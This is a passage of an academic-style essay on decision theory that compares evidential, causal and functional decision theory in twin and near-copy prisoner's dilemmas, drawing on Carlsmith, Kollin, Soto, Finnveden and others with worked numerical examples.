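Imperfect twins can share both motives and reasoning. Suppose Alice and Bob each follow the same reasoning in 80% of games, and otherwise act on a random impulse that they can feel. When Alice feels no impulse, she knows her choice comes from the reasoning. Bob follows the same reasoning with probability 0.8 and otherwise cooperates half the time, so her p is 0.9 and her r is 0.1. When she does feel an impulse, her act is no evidence about Bob's, so p and r are equal. The tickle defence therefore removes only the part of a correlation that depends on motives she can detect. It doesn't help an agent with poor self-knowledge, whose acts can still be evidence of motives she hasn't noticed.

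In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case in which an agent's choice is evidence about another of his choices. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he chooses the same way every time he sees red.

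John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, then he would also have paid in the other round, so he may have rigged the light he sees, which makes it weaker evidence. On one natural way of weighing the two rounds, his confidence falls to about 87%. An evidential reasoner who cares far more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays, although the coin landed before he chose and paying does nothing for him except give him better news. Knowing his motives wouldn't remove the correlation, because it comes from his certainty that he chooses alike in both rounds. Isaacs and Levinstein say that a twin could replace the memory loss. They acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed view about how to reason when one doesn't know which round it is. If they are right, the case is a reason not to act on such credences, but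 John still has them.

### A bet against the causal reasoner

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, argues that credences of this kind should guide choice after all. A causal reasoner's credence conditional on an act may differ from her opinion of what would happen if she performed it. Demski argues that if they differ and she might perform the act, a bookmaker can take money from her.

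Suppose Alice is a causal reasoner with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, and thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so c is 0.5. All the bets are too small to affect her choice.

1. Before she deliberates, the bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if Bob cooperates. She gets a refund if she herself defects. Her credence in Bob's cooperation given her own is 0.9, so she will pay 90 cents.
2. While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for just over 50 cents if she cooperates. As a causal reasoner, she thinks that if she were to cooperate, Bob would do so with probability 0.5, so she accepts.
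3. If she cooperates, she has lost nearly 40 cents whatever Bob does. If she defects, she gets her refund.
4. The bookmaker also offers a side bet, before she deliberates, that pays her 20 cents if she cooperates and costs her 20 cents if she defects. She considers this fair.

Altogether, Alice loses nearly 20 cents whatever either player does. In general, the most the bookmaker can win this way is q(p − c), where q is her credence that she will cooperate. Because c = qp + (1 − q)r, this equals q(1 − q)d, which is the covariance between the two players' choices under Alice's credences.

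Demski concludes that causal expectations should agree with evidential ones, so an adequate notion of causation has to include logical correlations. Alice would then evaluate cooperation using 0.9, as an evidentialist does. A causalist can object that Alice should anticipate the second offer and refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket she will later sell for 50. Levi would add that the prices she accepts while deliberating don't measure her credences.

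The argument also weakens as an act becomes less probable. If Alice has a 1% chance of cooperating, the bookmaker can win at most about 0.8 cents. If she is certain to defect, he can win nothing. Her credence c then equals r, so her two opinions agree about defecting, and they can differ about cooperating without her losing money. Lewis, who was sure he would rat, could therefore ignore the bookmaker. For agents that explore, Demski applies the requirement only to acts they take more often than the exploration rate. The argument is most effective against a causal reasoner who hasn't made up her mind.

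### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study self-predicting agents that condition on their own acts, as EDT recommends. An agent that plans ahead without limit ignores its credence about which act it will choose, so it doesn't commit the fallacy of treating a likely act as an advisable one. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, however, uses its self-predictions to estimate what it will do later. Spohn and Levi didn't allow for this use of credences about one's own acts, although the credences here concern later choices, not the present one.

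One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma that two such agents play repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. They are identical copies but don't know it. Each starts with credence α that the other has the same policy, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates if d exceeds one half.

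At the start d equals α, so if α is below one half, both agents defect. But each round of matching choices is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far against a defector. If the agents are copies, the history required only one such policy and had probability m. If they are not, it required two and had probability m². By Bayes' theorem, the credence that they are copies is now

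α / (α + (1 − α)m)

This exceeds one half when α is greater than m/(1 + m), which is the condition Meulemans and colleagues give. The table shows an example in which α starts at 0.1 and 5% of the policies in the pool always defect against a defector. In each round, half of the other policies that have defected so far stop defecting.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence that they are copies | Next choice |
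|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | defect |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | defect |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 | defect |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 | cooperate |

After four rounds the credence is just above one half, and from then on both agents cooperate, though they haven't been told they are twins or read each other's code. But experience can't always make up for a low starting value of α. If α had started at 0.04, the credence would never have risen above 0.46, and the agents would have defected forever. Meulemans and colleagues favor a large α because they generally prefer worlds that are simple to describe, which is an argument about which beliefs to start with.

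Their main theorem about repeated games allows both permanent cooperation and permanent defection. It assumes that every agent's beliefs keep a grain of uncertainty and give the actual course of events nonzero credence from the start. Each agent then eventually acts in the way that is best given its own beliefs, and its predictions of what actually happens become arbitrarily accurate. Both outcomes are possible because the agents don't test what would have happened after other choices. The agents are also idealized, with unlimited computing power. They are uncertain about which world they inhabit, and the example doesn't explain how a reasoner with limited computing power should estimate the output of a program it has already read.

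r is also undefined once the agents become certain that they will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues offer two ways to define it. One is to take the limit of a series of less certain beliefs, as Spohn did, but this again leaves open which series to use. The other is to give all the agents the same probability distribution over the ways their policies might be related, which an agent consults whenever it considers an act it is certain not to perform. This distribution comes from outside the agents' own reasoning and reflects constraints such as genetic kinship or a designer's decision to have a program play against itself.

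## From perfect twins to near copies

When a designer makes a program play against itself, the two players are identical, so nobody has to estimate how alike they are. Most pairs of agents differ in some way, even if only in what they can observe from their positions. An argument for cooperating that requires identical agents would apply to very few pairs, so it matters whether agents' decisions stay correlated when the agents differ slightly.

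### What the description settles

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pair of twins with no differences at all. In his case, Alice is a computer program that wants money only for herself. The authorities copy her, send the copy, Bob, a great distance away, and show each of them a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, which gives the payoffs of Table A. The case stipulates that:

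- the program is deterministic, so its state and its input at one moment fix its state at the next;
- Bob starts in exactly the same state as Alice, memories included;
- both receive identical inputs throughout;
- neither computer malfunctions.

The two therefore choose alike. They start in the same state and receive the same first input, so they are in the same state one step later. The same reasoning applies to every later step until they choose. Anyone who accepts the four stipulations and expects a mismatch has made a mistake in logic. The rooms are too far apart for a signal to cross in time, but this ensures only that neither choice causes the other.

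Alice has nothing to estimate unless she doubts that the description fits her and Bob. Suppose she is 99% sure that it does, and thinks that otherwise Bob tosses a coin. Then p is 0.995 and r is 0.005. So calling the two players "fully correlated" means both that they must match if the description is true and that Alice is certain it is true, and only the second claim is about a credence.

### Who controls whom

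Carlsmith holds that Alice in effect controls what Bob does. If she wants a sentence to appear on his whiteboard, she can write it on hers. Even if she is offered $10 million to make the two boards differ, no trick or sudden whim will do it. So she shouldn't consider what would happen if Bob cooperated and she did not. Carlsmith also objects that CDT has her compare amounts she has no reason to expect. If she starts out 99% confident that Bob will defect, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, yet she is certain to get $1 million if she cooperates.

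This control would extend to the past. Suppose the program was copied on Monday and the twins choose on Friday. By Monday there was already a fact about what the program would do with Friday's inputs. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it, and Carlsmith argues that if Alice is free on Friday, she is in a practical sense also free to decide what that fact was. She could later start up a third copy, untouched since Monday, and watch it make the same choice. He distinguishes this from changing the past, since the fact was the same on Monday as on Friday.

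A causal decision theorist can agree with every prediction here and still reject the word "control". The whiteboards show that Alice can know what Bob will write, which nobody disputed. Bob also has as good a claim to control Alice as she has to control him. Calling this control implies that Alice may treat Bob's act as up to her when she deliberates, which is what the two sides disagree about. Carlsmith's figures are harder to dismiss because they show how much an act's causal value can differ from what the agent expects to receive after performing it.

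Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, suggested instead in notes to Carlsmith that neither twin controls the other. In his view, one algorithm runs in both rooms and governs both twins, and there is no further fact about which twin is "you" until their inputs differ. He added that agents can cooperate while sharing much less than a whole mind, as long as they share the algorithm that makes the decision.

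His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Soares expects that he and Carlsmith would both recognize the game, do the same short calculation and arrive at the same answer. If each instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their drawings wouldn't match, because a drawing depends on memories and tastes that they don't share.

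This makes near copies much easier to find, but they match only on problems that the shared part can solve by itself. Soares concedes that people who are still torn between decision theories draw on far more than the shared part in Newcomb's problem, including their personality and whatever arguments they have just heard. Few other people share an algorithm that takes all of this as input. So two people can count on a shared algorithm only if both decide in a simple way and each has some reason to think that the other does.

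### A copy with something missing

Carlsmith doesn't think cooperation requires the agents to be perfect copies. Alice might wear a blue hat and Bob a red one, or the authorities might have changed Bob's values so that he wants paperclips while she wants a flourishing society. She could then no longer count on writing what she liked on his whiteboard. But their choices of button might still be strongly correlated, and if so, she should take that into account.

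Some small differences in input matter more than hats. Suppose a light tells Alice that Bob has already chosen, and Bob saw no such light. Some people who would otherwise cooperate will defect when they see the light, because they think they can no longer influence the other player's choice. The light is as small a change as the hat, but it can affect how Alice reasons about her choice.

Carlsmith finds it persuasive to imagine rehearsing with play money, but this argument is also weaker when the copy is imperfect. Against a perfect twin, every experiment would end in a match, however odd Alice's reasons for choosing. With nothing at stake, a near copy would soon start experimenting in different ways from Alice, and the matches would stop. Carlsmith answers that only the correlation under the real incentives should count. That is reasonable, but it means Alice can learn little about the real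 game from failures to match in rehearsal, and perhaps little from matches in other games too.

Donald Hobson raised the general problem in an online discussion of logical counterfactuals. He complained that the work he had seen divided the world into exact simulations of an agent and things totally different from it, with no clear account of agents that are only vaguely similar. One participant replied that a player could estimate the chance of a match for each act and calculate from that. The participant was then asked how, even in principle, a person would calculate those probabilities if a machine copied her but deleted a random 0.001% of the neurons, and she knew she was the original.

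Part of the challenge has an ordinary answer. The machine deletes about 860,000 of a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Because it picks them at random, a definite proportion of the possible copies would choose as the original does. With enough computing power, an outsider could simulate 10,000 damaged copies in the same room and count how many make the same choice as the original. If the original cooperates and 9,700 of the copies do too, p is about 0.97.

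The count does not give r, because the original never defected. To find r, the outsider would have to suppose some change that makes her defect, and r depends on the change. If her values were changed before the copying, most copies will inherit the change and defect too, so r will be low. If a stray particle disturbs only her final step, the copies are unaffected and r is about 0.97. She also cannot do the counting herself while she deliberates, because a full simulation of her own reasoning would reveal what she is about to choose.

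Another participant thought the answer depended on how much the parts that differ affect the decision. If the missing neurons play no role in it, the copy is effectively perfect for the purpose of the game. FDT seems well suited to this idea, because it compares agents only by the function they compute. But applying it requires a way to tell whether a slightly damaged function is still the same function.

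### Kollin's argument

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022), Sylvester Kollin argues that the correlation between two agents' decisions is not a probability, and that agents who follow FDT will therefore defect against nearly every twin they could meet in reality. His argument is mainly about updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a rule that covers every possible input, but he intends the conclusion to apply to FDT too.

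Kollin starts from the premise that no real agent can carry out an ideal decision theory in full. A real agent might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when planning becomes too hard, and two agents will probably do this differently. Kollin represents a decision procedure as a table that lists what to do in every possible situation. Two procedures are therefore different if their tables differ in even one entry, and each gets its own node in the graph. Both nodes have an arrow from the ideal theory, because each agent is trying to do what that theory recommends. Kollin assumes that the agents' errors are independent given the ideal recommendation.

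Now suppose that Alice and Bob each follow the ideal recommendation with probability 0.9, and that Alice thinks it equally likely to be either act. If she learns that she cooperates, the ideal recommendation is "cooperate" with probability 0.9, so

- p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- r = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Under Table B, cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so an evidential reasoner cooperates. But if Alice performs surgery on the output of her own procedure, she cuts the arrow leading to it from the ideal theory. Her choice then doesn't affect Bob's chance of cooperating, which stays at 0.5. Cooperating is now worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so under FDT she defects.

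Better approximations don't help. If each player follows the ideal recommendation 99.9% of the time, p rises to about 0.998, but the surgery still leaves Bob's probability of cooperating at 0.5, so defecting is still worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. The values change to 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting only if the two procedures are exactly the same. Kollin compares this to a causal decision theorist who believes that a physically perfect copy of her *is* her. She would cooperate with the copy until somebody painted one of the rooms a slightly different color. Algorithms match more often than bodies because they include much less, but a small difference between them would still end the cooperation.

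He concludes that a theory like FDT should condition on the output of the agent's procedure instead of performing surgery on it. Conditional probabilities change only gradually as two agents become less alike.

### When the evidential reasoner defects too

The values 0.82 and 0.18 also appeared in the earlier example of two graduates of one school who didn't know whether it was strict or lax. In Kollin's graph, the ideal theory takes the place of the school, and the evidential case for cooperating has the same weakness. If Alice knows what the ideal theory recommends, she learns nothing more about Bob's act from her own. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" one choice from the other.

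The correlation can weaken even when Alice isn't certain what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose she is 90% confident that it recommends cooperating. If she defects, the two most likely explanations are that it recommends defecting and that she has slipped, and these are equally probable given the error rates. So r is 0.5, while p is about 0.89. Cooperating is worth 2.67 and defecting is worth 3, so she defects. With these error rates, an evidential reasoner cooperates only while her confidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating is between about 9% and 85%. That is uncomfortable for an agent trying to find out what the ideal theory recommends, because she would lose her reason to cooperate if she succeeded.

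The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for near copies. A copy that keeps 99.999% of the original's neurons probably keeps most of her bad habits of reasoning. If Alice and Bob tend to make the same mistakes, her defection is still evidence of his even when she knows the ideal recommendation. Kollin himself suggests that there might be conventional ways of approximating a decision theory, which would raise the correlation.

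He admits that conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Agents with little computing power might overlook the correlation between them. Two developers might also start their programs from slightly different principles, and the programs might then become even less alike as they improved themselves. He claims only that, other things being equal, conditioning makes cooperation between similar agents more robust. He takes as a starting point that a reasonable theory should recommend such cooperation, and accepts that each theory is correct by its own standard.

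### How likely an exact match has to be

A defender of FDT can reply that Alice needn't be certain that Bob runs her function. The thresholds for α, 0.001 under Table A and at least one third under Table B, then apply to her credence in an exact match. If that credence is 1%, and she thinks Bob is otherwise equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth $505,000 and defecting $496,000 under Table A. Under Table B, cooperating is then worth about 1.5 and defecting about 3.

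Kollin accepts the reply in principle but thinks the credence would be too low, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a decision theory and the slightest difference between two of them breaks the tie. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine the probability of a match. There are infinitely many whole numbers, yet two people asked to name one may well both say seven. If one developer built Alice and Bob and gave them the same shortcuts, a credence of one third in an exact match might be modest, though it would be absurd for two humans. Under Table A, the reply needs a credence of only one in a thousand, so it may succeed for many pairs of programs.

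Soares has a more general reason for treating imperfect likeness as uncertainty about perfect likeness. He discusses predictors, but the idea carries over to twins. A decision problem can be divided into the case where the predictor reasoned accurately about the agent and the case where it made a mistake. The rival decision theories agree about how to combine the cases, he argues, so if they disagree about the whole problem, they must already disagree about what to do when the predictor is accurate. (He says that he has jotted down what looks like a proof but hasn't checked it carefully.)

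The worked example can be divided in this way because following the ideal recommendation 90% of the time is equivalent to following it 80% of the time and tossing a coin the other 20%. Alice and Bob therefore both follow it without tossing a coin with probability 0.64. In the remaining cases at least one of them tosses a coin, so their choices are independent. A credence of 0.64 in a tie is enough for cooperation under Table B, and gives the same 2.46 and 1.72 as before.

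Whether an FDT agent may use this division depends on what she counts as a tie. When both players follow the recommendation, their outputs agree because they have the same source. Kollin would say that the players are still running different procedures, since their tables differ elsewhere, and that surgery on one does not affect the other. Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor who is right a certain percentage of the time is always equivalent to a mixture of an infallible predictor and something else. The mixture yields the right p and r, which is all an evidential reasoner needs. An FDT agent also needs it to be true that in 64% of cases Bob's act depends on the output Alice is setting.

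### What counts as the function

Kollin's complete table may be a stricter test than FDT requires. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, F stands for the output of one function on one set of inputs, which corresponds to a single entry in the table. Two calculators can agree on 6288 + 1048 even if one fails on numbers above a million. Similarly, perhaps Alice and Bob can share the entry for a simple prisoner's dilemma but differ on harder problems.

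Kollin considers a version of this in which both players follow the ideal theory on easy problems and approximate it on the rest. He objects that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, which is unlikely if one of them has more computing power. The objection is convincing if the node stands for the whole set of easy problems, but it doesn't affect a node that stands for one entry.

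The inputs to F include the agent's probabilities, her graph of what depends on what, and everything she has observed. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers intervening only on a single entry, FDT's recommendation to agents who share all three. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one a guard and the other an inmate. Because they have observed different roles, each sets an output that the other isn't computing, and both defect. Before learning their roles, both would have wanted to commit to cooperating in either role.

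If the twins observe different things, they can use Dai's remedy for the numbered copies and follow a single rule that covers both roles. Kollin mentions the same remedy for games in which the players' payoffs differ. The remedy doesn't help if Alice and Bob started with different probabilities, since they may then arrive at different rules. Two people who agree about the game but disagree slightly about tomorrow's weather have different inputs, strictly speaking, although the disagreement doesn't affect their choice.

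The obvious response is to leave out whatever doesn't matter to the decision. A reader of Kollin's post argues that Kollin takes the rules about logical nodes too seriously. An agent adds these nodes to her model of the world because they help her predict what will happen when she decides, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. On this view, Alice can give herself and Bob a single node, with a chance of error on each side. This fits Soares's remark that people share a small part of their reasoning. It also fits how Yudkowsky and Soares treat a predictor, which has an accurate representation of the agent's function but doesn't run it.

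In the worked example, Alice could apply the surgery to the ideal recommendation instead of to her own output. The table compares the three calculations, using the payoffs from Table B.

| What Alice supposes | Bob cooperates if she supposes "cooperate" | Bob cooperates if she supposes "defect" | Value of "cooperate" | Value of "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns her own act | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.72 |
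| She sets her own output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| She sets the ideal recommendation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.89 | 1.29 |

The last row includes the chance that Alice herself fails to follow the recommendation. It favors cooperation even more strongly than conditioning does, but it is hard to see why she is entitled to set something that she only approximates. Kollin argues that agents who act as if they were the ideal reasoner would end up defecting. Each would expect the other to cooperate because he wrongly imagines himself to be ideal, and would try to exploit that mistake.

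Letting the agent choose her own nodes also creates a problem for the view that dependence is a fact about two procedures. Alice needs some reason to draw one node instead of two. If her reason is that near copies usually choose alike, she is relying on p and r, as the evidentialist already does. If her reason is that a single node leads to better payoffs, she is drawing the graph to get the result she wants. It is also unclear how many agents' decisions a single node should cover. Hobson asks whether an agent who supposes that she defects should suppose that every agent with her decision theory does so in every prisoner's dilemma, or even that early humans defected on one another and died out. One could also define a "genetic decision theory" that counts identical twins as one agent because they share their genes. Twins who followed it would cooperate, but only because of how it defines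 an agent.

### Close approximations

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, extend FDT's advice to near copies. Their FDT agent expects the other player to match her because that player is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin points out that they don't explain why a close approximation would be enough. He guesses that they may be relying on a high credence in an exact match. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their account of the twins by stipulating that both follow the same course of reasoning.

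FDT can handle one kind of approximation without a new definition. Kollin grants that if Bob's procedure takes Alice's recommendations and adds noise, there is an arrow from her output to his. Setting her output then changes his act most of the time, and she cooperates if the noise is slight. A copy with some neurons missing might seem to fit this description better than two agents who have each approximated an ideal theory independently.

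However, the arrow runs only from Alice to Bob. If the noise enters after the reasoning, for example because Bob's hand slips, he can regard the reasoning as shared and cooperate for the same reason she does. But if the noise damages the reasoning itself, Bob has his own procedure, and setting its output doesn't affect what Alice does, so under FDT he defects. His choice is then not her recommendation plus a little noise, so the arrow she based her cooperation on should not have been in her graph.

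## What could show an estimate of correlation to be right or wrong

When two agents are similar but not identical, someone has to estimate p and r, and careful people can reach different estimates. Weather forecasters who disagree can wait and see whether it rains, but Alice performs only one act, so Bob's choice can count for or against only one of her two estimates, the one for the act she performs.

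### An estimate nobody can check

Suppose two onlookers watch Alice and Bob play once under Table B. Both put p at 0.9, but one puts r at 0.1 and the other at 0.7. An evidential reasoner with the first onlooker's credences would cooperate, as in the earlier examples. With the second onlooker's credences, she would defect, because defecting is worth 3.8 and cooperating 2.7. Alice and Bob both cooperate. This gives neither onlooker a reason to reconsider, because they disagreed only about what Bob would do if Alice defected. If they had instead disagreed about p, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, Bob's cooperation would have favored the 0.9 estimate by a factor of 1.5.

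Soto argued in 2024 that estimates of correlation are subjective in a way that ordinary estimates in mathematics are not. Two people who disagree about what a program outputs can run it to find out. But if they disagree about what Bob's program outputs given that Alice's outputs D, and Alice's in fact outputs C, they can run both programs and still disagree.

Soto contrasts this with questions about physics, where one can in principle work out what would have happened under different laws by changing the equations and calculating. That method fails if someone asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem, a proven claim about whole numbers, would still be true if the second digit of π were 9, because the supposition puts in doubt the mathematics needed for the calculation. Someone who had seen a proof that such a digit would make the theorem false would answer "false", while someone who hadn't might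 say 50%. The answer depends on how much of known mathematics one holds fixed, and Soto sees no reason to favor any particular amount.

He accepts that capable agents will come to agree about mathematical facts, because those who don't will make false predictions. But they can reach the same predictions using different rules of thumb, and they also use these rules to form opinions about acts that nobody performs. Two agents could therefore agree about every theorem and every program's output and still disagree forever about r.

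The argument is weaker for perfect twins. Alice may be able to prove that her program and Bob's always give the same output, even if she doesn't know what that output is. If she then gives any credence to defecting, she can't keep r at 0.5, because she would be giving credence to a combination she has proved impossible. She has no such proof for near copies, so the rules of thumb matter much more there.

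Soto gives an example in which two agents fail to cooperate because of such a disagreement. Alice is considering a commitment that she thinks Bob might welcome. She studies his program, and her rules of thumb suggest that he would respond badly, so she drops the idea. Bob has considered the same commitment and concluded that he would reciprocate, so he is surprised when Alice doesn't make it. Because she never makes it, neither of their predictions about his response is tested, and they could repeat the failure indefinitely.

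Talking may not help agents estimate each other's decisions. If Alice says, "If you say 'coconut', I will cooperate," Bob learns for certain that her program outputs that sentence. He still has to estimate what the program will do if he says "coconut" and if he says "banana", using only his own rules of thumb. Soto nevertheless thinks the most useful rules will probably be much the same everywhere. He gives about a 20% chance that agents far more intelligent than people would fail to coordinate for this reason if coordination were their only aim.

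### Pooling the rules of thumb

Soto also proposes a way to settle such disagreements. Two members of a group are considering an act that is slightly bad for them but might be evidence that a distant agent will do something they would like. One thinks the probability that the distant agent will do this is 0.9 if the group acts and 0.3 if it doesn't. The other thinks the probability is nearly the same either way. The distant agent is too complex for either of them to predict directly.

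Averaging the two members' figures would ignore how each of them arrived at those figures. Soto suggests comparing their rules of thumb instead. Each member applies their rules to other mathematical questions, whose answers they can check, and the group gives more weight to the rules that predict better. A more thorough method is to enter all the rules as traders in a single market of the kind used in logical induction, and to give that market everything either member has observed. The rules then compete directly, so a rule can't score well merely because the same member's other rules were worse. This would take far more computation.

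The proposal rests on a reply to the subjectivity argument. Each decision tests only one of an agent's two estimates, but the agent doesn't know beforehand which one, and uses the same rules for both. A rule that handles unperformed acts badly should therefore also do badly on some of the acts that agents do perform, and its errors will show over many cases.

The reply works only if the cases vary in the right way. Suppose Alice has played 100 partners with the same training as hers and 100 with different training. She cooperated with all of the first group, and 90 of them cooperated. She defected against all of the second group, and 50 of them cooperated. Two rules fit this record equally well.

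| | Matching rule | Friendly-partner rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training, Alice cooperates | 0.9 cooperate | 0.9 cooperate | 90 of 100 |
| Same training, Alice defects | 0.1 cooperate | 0.9 cooperate | no cases |
| Different training, Alice cooperates | 0.5 cooperate | 0.5 cooperate | no cases |
| Different training, Alice defects | 0.5 cooperate | 0.5 cooperate | 50 of 100 |

When Alice's partner shares her training, cooperating is worth 2.7 under both rules, while defecting is worth 1.4 under the matching rule and 4.6 under the friendly-partner rule. She does better to cooperate if the matching rule is right and to defect if the friendly-partner rule is right, but another thousand games of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Games with a bigger reward for defecting might lead Alice to defect against partners with her training. But those partners would see the bigger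 reward too, so their defection could be a response to the payoffs and would reveal little about r in the original game.

Soto acknowledges that his method relies on trusting rules to work beyond the cases they were tested on. He says people do this all the time and thinks it is the best anyone can hope for. He also notes that training the rules for longer can defeat the purpose, because an agent may have to learn so much to find a good rule for comparing two possibilities that it discovers one of them is false.

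### When influence runs one way

Pooling is meant to produce one estimate for everybody, but Alice's and Bob's values of d can differ without either being mistaken. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* defines d separately for each agent, using that agent's own credences, and calls it the agent's "acausal influence" on the other.

The two values can differ even if both agents have the same credences about the four worlds. In an earlier example, p is 0.5, r is 0.1 and Alice is 90% likely to cooperate. Her d is 0.4. Bob finds that Alice cooperates with probability 0.98 if he cooperates and 0.83 if he defects, so his d is a little under 0.15. Alice's d is larger because each d is the covariance between the two choices divided by the variance of the choice that serves as evidence, and her choice varies less than Bob's. The square root of the product of the two values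 is 0.24. This is the correlation coefficient, which is the same for both agents but can't replace p and r.

If two agents share credences, one agent's d can't be zero while the other's is positive, unless one of the choices is certain. One-way influence therefore requires the agents to know different things. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person paid. To start, one person picked at random receives a random report instead.

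Carol is on Alice's right and Bob is on her left. Alice already has good evidence about what Carol did, so her own choice adds little to it. But she knows nothing about Bob's choice, so hers is still evidence about his. Everyone in the circle is in the same position. There is a one-in-three chance that Alice's report about Carol was the random one, which leaves her a little influence over Carol. In a larger circle this chance would be smaller.

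Finnveden then simplifies the case so that anyone can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has a d of 0.5 for Bob, Bob has 0.5 for Carol, and Carol has 0.5 for Alice. Every d in the other direction is zero. If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, who can influence her, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Each of them should therefore help the person who can influence them, even though they can't influence that person.

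Because of this asymmetry, there is no single number for how correlated Alice and Bob are that each could look up and act on. Each combination of choices could still have an objective probability. Even then, people with different evidence would have different conditional probabilities, as two doctors may if only one has seen the X-ray. Soto's argument threatens objectivity more seriously, because his agents can have all the same evidence and still disagree about r.

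### Paying to learn about a correlation

An evidential reasoner will sometimes pay to find out more about d. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test will show either that d is 0.5 for both of them or that it is 0.1 for both. On average, sending the money gains 50 cents if d is 0.5 and loses 70 cents if it is 0.1. If the two results are equally likely, an agent who sends the money without testing expects to lose 10 cents. An agent who sends it only if the test shows that d is 0.5 expects to gain 25 cents, so the test is worth up to 25 cents. Finnveden finds that in symmetrical cases like this, agents will always buy the evidence if it is cheap enough and could change their decision.

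In the circle, it matters whose influence an agent investigates. Suppose each d of 0.5 comes from uncertainty about whether the influence is total or absent, where both are equally likely and the three pairs are independent. Anyone can pay 10 cents to learn which is true for one pair. If Alice has influence over Bob, she should expect him to adopt the policy that corresponds to hers, whatever hers is.

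| Alice's policy | Price of the test | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipt from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send without testing | $0 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if Alice influences Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send only if Carol influences Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice checks her own influence over Bob, she should expect Bob to check his influence over Carol, and half the time he will find none and send nothing. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, Bob will check whether Alice influences him. In the cases that matter to her, Alice does influence Bob, so he always sends the money. Finnveden finds it "quite wild" that an agent should have no interest in learning whom it can influence, except as evidence about something else. The result depends on the assumption that an agent's choice gives no evidence about anything the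 others observe before they choose.

The relevant influence is the agent's own at the time of choosing. Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each choosing a program to act for them, where each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice could choose a program whose decision is closely correlated with that of a similar program, which Bob has a 50% chance of choosing. Her program would pay because, given that correlation, its expected gain from paying is $4. But Alice's choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, so she does better by choosing a program that never pays.

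Some evidence about d is ordinary. For example, if Alice knows which algorithms resemble hers but is unsure which algorithm Bob uses, a fact about his background could help. Finnveden also considers a case where Alice has read both programs but is confused about how to get from the code to conditional probabilities. She might then use a test to learn what she would conclude after further reflection. Soto's argument is a problem for this kind of test, because someone with different rules of thumb might reflect just as carefully and reach a different conclusion.

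Finnveden's analysis gives a way to check whether an agent's estimates are consistent. Given the assumption about prediction, new evidence can raise or lower d, but the expected value of d after the evidence equals its value now. An agent who expects a test to show a d of 1 or 0 with equal probability should therefore estimate d at 0.5 before the test. If Alice expects honest inquiry to lower her d on average, something is already wrong with her estimate. The rule doesn't apply to evidence about the choice that d concerns. If Carol learns what Alice chose, Carol's d for Alice falls to zero, because both conditional probabilities become 1 or both become 0.

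### Counting who meets whom

If many pairs play the same game, an outsider can count how often the two players in a pair act alike. Biologists and economists do this for populations in which each individual is born to cooperate or defect rather than choosing. Theodore Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) defines an index of assortativity for such populations as the proportion of cooperators' partners who are cooperators minus the proportion of defectors' partners who are cooperators. The index has the same form as d, with frequencies in place of credences.

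Let x be the share of cooperators in the population and a the index. One can count the mixed pairs starting either from the cooperators or from the defectors, and both counts must give the same total. As Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out, it follows that:

- a cooperator's partner cooperates with frequency a + (1 − a)x
- a defector's partner cooperates with frequency (1 − a)x

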